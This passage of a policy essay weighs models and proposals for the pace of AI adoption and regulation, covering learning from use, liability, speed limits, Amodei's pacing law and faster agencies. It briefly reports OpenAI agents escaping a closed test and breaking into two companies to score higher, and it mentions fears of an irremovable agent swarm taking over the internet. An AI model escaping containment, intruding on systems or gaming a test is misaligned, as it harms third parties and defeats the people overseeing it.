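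In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that learning depends on use. His model has two periods, and if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy using it.

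Suppose full use is worth 1 unit in each period but causes 3 units of damage if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. At a 30 percent chance of harm, expected damage is 0.9, so use is worthwhile even without learning. At 35 percent, expected damage is 1.05, so use is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. The table shows what share of the economy should ideally use the technology in the first period. For laboratory learning, it assumes that researchers have a 50 percent chance of detecting harm if it exists.

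| How society learns | Can it stop use later? | Best first-period use at 30% chance of harm | Best first-period use at 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 59% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

These figures come directly from the payoffs Gans describes, because two formulas in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips. Their pattern matches his conclusions.

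At a 35 percent chance of harm, using the technology everywhere loses an average of 0.05 units in the first period. But there is a 65 percent chance that it proves safe, and society then gains a full unit in the second period. If it proves harmful, society stops. The information is therefore worth more than the expected loss. If society cannot stop, it should use the technology in only part of the economy, which lowers the chance of finding the harm but limits the damage if there is any. Acemoglu and Lensman's case is closest to the last row, where waiting means losing one period of benefits and laboratory testing reveals just as much as deployment.

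The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. The Franklin Institute could study boiler explosions in a quarry, but it did so only because steamboats had already exploded. Laboratory tests can show whether an AI model can break into a computer network, but they are much worse at predicting what happens after people change their behavior. Gans gives the example of a school where AI makes it harder to assess students and may demotivate them at first, but later gives them new ways to learn.

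A middle course is to let a limited number of people use the technology. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper column, Gans recommends small experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit them. This works best for common harms, because a trial with 1,000 users would probably miss a harm that affects one in 100,000.

### Reversing course in time

Reversibility depends on oversight as well as on the technology, though Gans treats it as a property of the technology alone. In his reversible case, officials who discover harm stop it at the start of the next period. If they need 20 years to enforce a rule, use of the technology is effectively irreversible for those 20 years, even if the technology would be easy to switch off.

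Past regulatory responses took from 35 days, for trading halts after the 2010 crash, to more than 50 years, for leaded petrol. The case for deploying a technology quickly to learn from it is therefore strong where a working institution can act on what people learn, and much weaker where that institution does not exist yet.

Gans suggests building some of that capacity beforehand. Under one proposal he discusses, governments would license private regulators that compete to meet government-set goals, and AI companies would have to hire them. Such preparation makes AI less dangerous to use, but it also makes learning about harm less urgent, so it can either raise or lower the best speed of adoption.

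### Advance rules or liability afterwards

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans compares rules set in advance with liability for two competing versions of a technology. One version initially does more harm than good, but one further improvement would make it worth using despite the damage. In the model, banning research on this version is worse than banning its use, because a research ban leaves the existing version on the market. A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as a ban on use, because it still allows people to use an improved version.

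Liability often does better still, because Gans assumes that officials can tax only harms they have evidence for, whereas a company that may have to pay later will also consider harms nobody has proved. But his ranking covers only harms that a better product can outweigh, so it does not extend to catastrophes.

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a product earns a company $1 billion but carries a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would not sell it. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and it would sell the product. Insurance does not solve this if the policy excludes the harm or covers only part of it. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema, proposes punitive damages as the remedy. They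 could help if a smaller accident came first, but a bankrupt company cannot pay them.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxes and liability generally fail to produce the best outcome if developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and regulators cannot observe what developers really believe. For example, if a court would award $1 billion for a harm, a regulator who sees a 10 percent chance of that harm would put the developer's expected cost at $100 million, while a developer who sees a 1 percent chance would put it at only $10 million.

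In their solution, a regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. But it requires a regulator that can judge the test results when the product is ready.

Efficient regulation after a product's release can also discourage companies from looking for harm beforehand. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a regulator that can fine a firm, ban its product or conduct its own investigation of the harm. In the model, the most efficient use of these powers gives the firm less reason to investigate, so a regulator that wants the firm to investigate early has to accept some less efficient decisions later.

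The timing of AI releases and the liability for harm may need to change together. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gans models a bank and an attacker who both search for flaws in the bank's software. Releasing an AI model to the bank first gives it time to fix them. Making the bank fully liable for a breach is not always best, because an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry, and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. As the bank's head start gets longer, the best level of liability stays the same or rises.

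### Making use of a delay

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both from using a technology and from waiting. They study a cap on how far a company may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap lets a company go slower if it privately learns of a danger, but prevents it from going faster if it stands to gain more than society from taking risks. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company may learn.

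They also consider a version in which delay gives society time to build institutions and write legal rules. This version comes closest to a model of oversight lag. Harm becomes harder to fix as the technology spreads, so a lower cap both limits the damage and makes a remedy more likely. But they assume the speed at which society finds a remedy, and they don't say where the cap should be or who would enforce it.

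*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan (not to be confused with Joshua Gans), models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and to delay each stage of AI development by no more than a year. In the model, delay reduces the risk only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

In his main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months at most. Safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all of the developer's computing power. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

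Gan's preferred strategy is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a developer that starts a year late can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this strategy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. These numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not on measurements.

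The same condition applies to building institutions. An extra year helps if officials spend it training inspectors and agreeing on tests, but nobody has measured how much they achieve in that time. Congress did not pass a strong steamboat law until 16 years after the Franklin Institute's report. Europe has postponed its high-risk AI duties, which gives officials more time, but companies can keep deploying the technology in the meantime.

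## How the main policy positions read the evidence

An extra year helps inspectors and courts more if serious harm is close and they can use the time well. Writers on AI policy disagree about both conditions. Some believe slow adoption already gives institutions decades to adapt, or that courts have most of the law they need. Others want companies to slow AI development, or governments to speed up oversight.

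### Waiting for adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades because people must first turn new AI methods into products, then learn to use them, then change organizations and laws to suit them. In their view, better models do little to speed up the later steps.

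*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does harm when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, so society can intervene at many points. For example, a doctor who considers leaving a diagnosis to a chatbot still faces the risk of malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, instead of drastic limits on development.

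Early figures support them on the economy. In 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was still average and unemployment was below 5 percent. But a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption immediately. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically, use of the reasoning models jumped without users having to learn anything.

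Slow adoption has not always given institutions enough time. In five of the seven historical cases with a date for mass use, someone was enforcing rules before half of American homes had the technology. But steamboats and cars had both killed people within about four years of first commercial use, and Congress then took decades to act effectively.

Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy so far, but asks what would happen if AI began to improve itself. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening by 2028 at 60 percent. Thompson concludes that AI's risks, some of them unknown even to developers, could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep dangerous products off the market.

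In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not hold back an attacker, who has no organization to reform before misusing a model. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have had the advantage of better access to their own systems. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biological material whether or not AI supplied the instructions.

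They also doubt that restrictions on releasing models would last. Nuclear controls have worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

That is a good argument against relying on permanent restrictions, but it also contradicts the claim that institutions have decades to adapt. If attackers can get a dangerous ability within months, hospitals and power grids need defenses within months too. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, from a World Bank conference, had described society as "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, but in the 2026 reply he and Kapoor call the American government's work on resilience underwhelming, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. They see some value in testing models before release, which could give defenders a head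 start.

Harm can also begin inside a laboratory, without any customer adopting the technology. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to score higher on the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary barriers, such as a properly isolated network, would have stopped the agents. That is probably true, and it fits their view that people can control AI through limits outside the model. But they also wrote that such control did not seem particularly hard, and a leading AI laboratory failed at it.

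They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had begun across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily lead to faster adoption, so the forecast for the economy may still hold, but the claim that harm comes only after deployment now looks much weaker.

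### Relying on general law

Dickinson thinks institutions need little extra time because most of the necessary law already exists. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the lie, and courts can apply negligence law to machines that nobody had imagined when judges developed that law. A legislature that writes a special law has to guess how the technology will develop. Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape any such law, because they gain a great deal from favorable rules while each member of the public loses only a little. Revising rules is so laborious for agencies that outdated ones stay in force, a problem lawyers call ossification.

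Several historical episodes support him. Edison proposed a voltage limit that would have hurt mainly his rivals, Sweden had to relax its licensing of computer registers after nine years, and many American prosecutors preferred old theft laws to the new computer crime laws.

Dickinson is less convincing about haste. He cites more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 as a sign of the urge to legislate, but most bills never become law. Congress considered its first steamboat safety bill 14 years before it passed any such law, and 28 years before it passed one that worked.

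General law also failed many people while legislators waited. Before workers' compensation, nearly half of the families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer, and many steamboat owners had too little money to be worth suing.

Dickinson accepts some new laws, but wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general". Workers' compensation was general, since it covered factory machines of every kind without naming any. American rules on accounting controls were also general, and came to govern computers although Congress had not written them as computer law. Laws like these remain useful as technology changes, which is a good reason to prefer them where they are adequate.

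But legislatures still had to pass them. And the steamboat act of 1852, which has the strongest evidence of preventing deaths of any law in the historical cases, was very specific to one technology, even setting a maximum boiler pressure.

General law should work best for AI when a victim can show who caused the harm and that person or company can pay. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with every AI law, but he does not think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on this and agrees, because liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

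### Slowing development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society might need more time, partly to strengthen oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

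Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible federal law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each leading company, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also bar developers from using a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve future leading models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

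The table compares this wait with other periods.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Wait that Anthropic has agreed to try voluntarily | 14 days |
| From the 2010 crash to the first new trading halts | 35 days |
| From the first American order for a commercial autogiro to its certification, 1931 | 49 days |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
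| Shortest historical lag from first commercial use to an enforced rule | 3 years |
| Median gap between a first rule and an enforced rule | 14 years |
| Median lag from first commercial use to an enforced rule | 30.5 years |

The proposed 90-day wait is less than 1 percent of the median lag, so one such wait is unlikely to produce a new oversight institution. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. That is 77 days, about as long as the proposed wait.

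The wait, however, is meant to give an existing institution time to examine one product, like the seven weeks in which officials certified the autogiro. METR published its second review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, at least 66 days after the report. METR had other work in those months, so this does not show how fast it could go, but 60 days looks tight for a useful examination unless evaluators start before the model is finished.

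The wait would also delay AI progress by only a few months, according to estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which used a model built by the AI Futures Project. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. By the same method, this slows AI progress by only two or three days, because other research continued.

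Lifland supports the wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's plan allows far too little time if Lifland's estimate is right, but the political obstacles Amodei describes could prevent Lifland's plan from ever starting.

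David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups cannot afford. He also says the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

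Sacks is right that fixed costs can favor large companies. Congress eventually exempted smaller companies from the costly outside tests required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A law on advanced AI could do the same from the start, as Illinois did by placing its main duties on very large developers. Amodei's proposals also target leading AI companies, not every business that adapts a small model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, which an exemption could leave uncovered.

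A company's support for a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is good. Edison campaigned for a voltage limit that would have crippled his competitors. Early aviation companies asked for federal safety rules because they thought passengers would not fly without them, and the public gained as well. More useful questions are who would write the rule's tests, who could change them and whether a new competitor could pass them.

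### Making institutions faster

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Some writers would rather speed up political institutions than slow down AI.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the American government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other industries and purposes to new technologies. They adapt the term from "technical debt", which programmers build up when quick fixes make later work harder. In June 2026, for instance, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly, but it left no rule that another company could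 follow or a court could readily review.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data. They argue that an industry body could not do the job alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that this authority works only because it enforces federal law under the supervision of the SEC. The history of boilers supports their view, since the engineers' code of 1914 had no legal force until a state or city adopted it.

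A new agency can start work quickly once a legislature has given it clear powers. Steamboat inspectors were working under the 1852 Act about four months after it became law, and federal aviation rules were fully in force within 14 months of the 1926 Act. Sweden passed its data law and began licensing in the same year. But these agencies could use tests and licenses that already existed or were easy to design. Europe still lacks many of the standards its AI inspectors need, more than three years after the Commission requested them.

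Money is another obstacle. The US government's AI testing center has a budget of about $10 million a year, Kornbluh reports, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion to oversee drugs. She recommends giving an AI agency its own source of funding and firm deadlines. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give federal agencies six months to publish safety standards for different levels of AI hazard. That deadline looks optimistic given Europe's experience.

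Agencies often miss deadlines, so Kornbluh also suggests rules that take effect automatically when they do. Congress has set deadlines for hazardous waste rules both with and without such a fallback. In 1976 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write its main hazardous waste rules, and the agency took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress set a series of deadlines for treatment standards. This time, a ban on disposing of the waste on land would eventually take effect if the agency had not set a standard. The agency issued the first standards on time in November 1986 and the last in May 1990, when the final ban was due.

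The same agency did much better when delay had an automatic consequence, although by then it also had more experience, and it gave companies extra time for some wastes because there were too few treatment plants. This is the best evidence that a procedural change can shorten a lag, though only the part after legislators have agreed on a law.

Preparing rules before a crisis has a mixed record. Congress had the Franklin Institute's draft steamboat law for 16 years before it passed a strong law. But after the 2010 flash crash, the SEC could adapt a kind of trading halt that exchanges had used since the 1980s. A prepared rule seems to help most when an agency already has the power to adopt it.

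The first halts also had an expiry date, and the price bands that replaced them began as a trial. A temporary rule is easier to accept because a mistake lasts only a short time. But this was one agency and one industry, and nobody can say how long a permanent rule would have taken to adopt. Expiry dates also give companies a reason to delay expensive changes in the hope that the rule will lapse.

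AI tools for regulators have no comparable track record. They could search incident reports for patterns or help officials draft rules and read public comments. That would save little time if the longest delay is in reaching political agreement, as the steamboat and car cases suggest. Agencies can also be slow to adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. The SEC's trading audit trail, also a tool for regulators, took 14 years to complete.

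A fast new agency might also be unstable. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the President fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. She proposes writing specific duties into the statute and letting citizens and state attorneys general enforce them. This would protect the rules from a hostile President but make them harder to revise, which is the problem Dickinson warns about.

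### The facts in dispute

Officials can concentrate on how many people use AI and for what if harm follows adoption, but if it follows capability they also have to examine models that nobody outside the company has used. Both kinds of harm already exist. Families have sued over public chatbots, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Incident reports could help show which kind of harm is growing faster if they recorded whether the model had been released to the public and how many people were using it. The case for pacing would be stronger if serious incidents increased more in step with new models than with the number of users.

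Whether society can reverse the harm matters just as much. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on recovery and Dickinson's reliance on damages both work better when the harm is limited and victims survive it. Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and that people cannot easily remove. In September 2026, he thought this might become possible within 6 to 12 months. The OpenAI incident showed that agents can escape a test, but it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it doesn't show whether people could stop a more capable swarm.

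The positions also differ on how easily legislators can correct an early rule. The European Union amended its AI Act 2 years after it entered into force. Britain relaxed its electric lighting law after 6 years and Sweden its computer licensing after 9, while the United States took 14 years to replace its weak steamboat law. All four laws were eventually corrected, so they cannot show how many bad laws survive, but they are evidence against the idea that a legislature's first attempt is permanent. The first three changes mainly gave companies more time or freedom, while the steamboat law, which took the longest to fix, needed strengthening.
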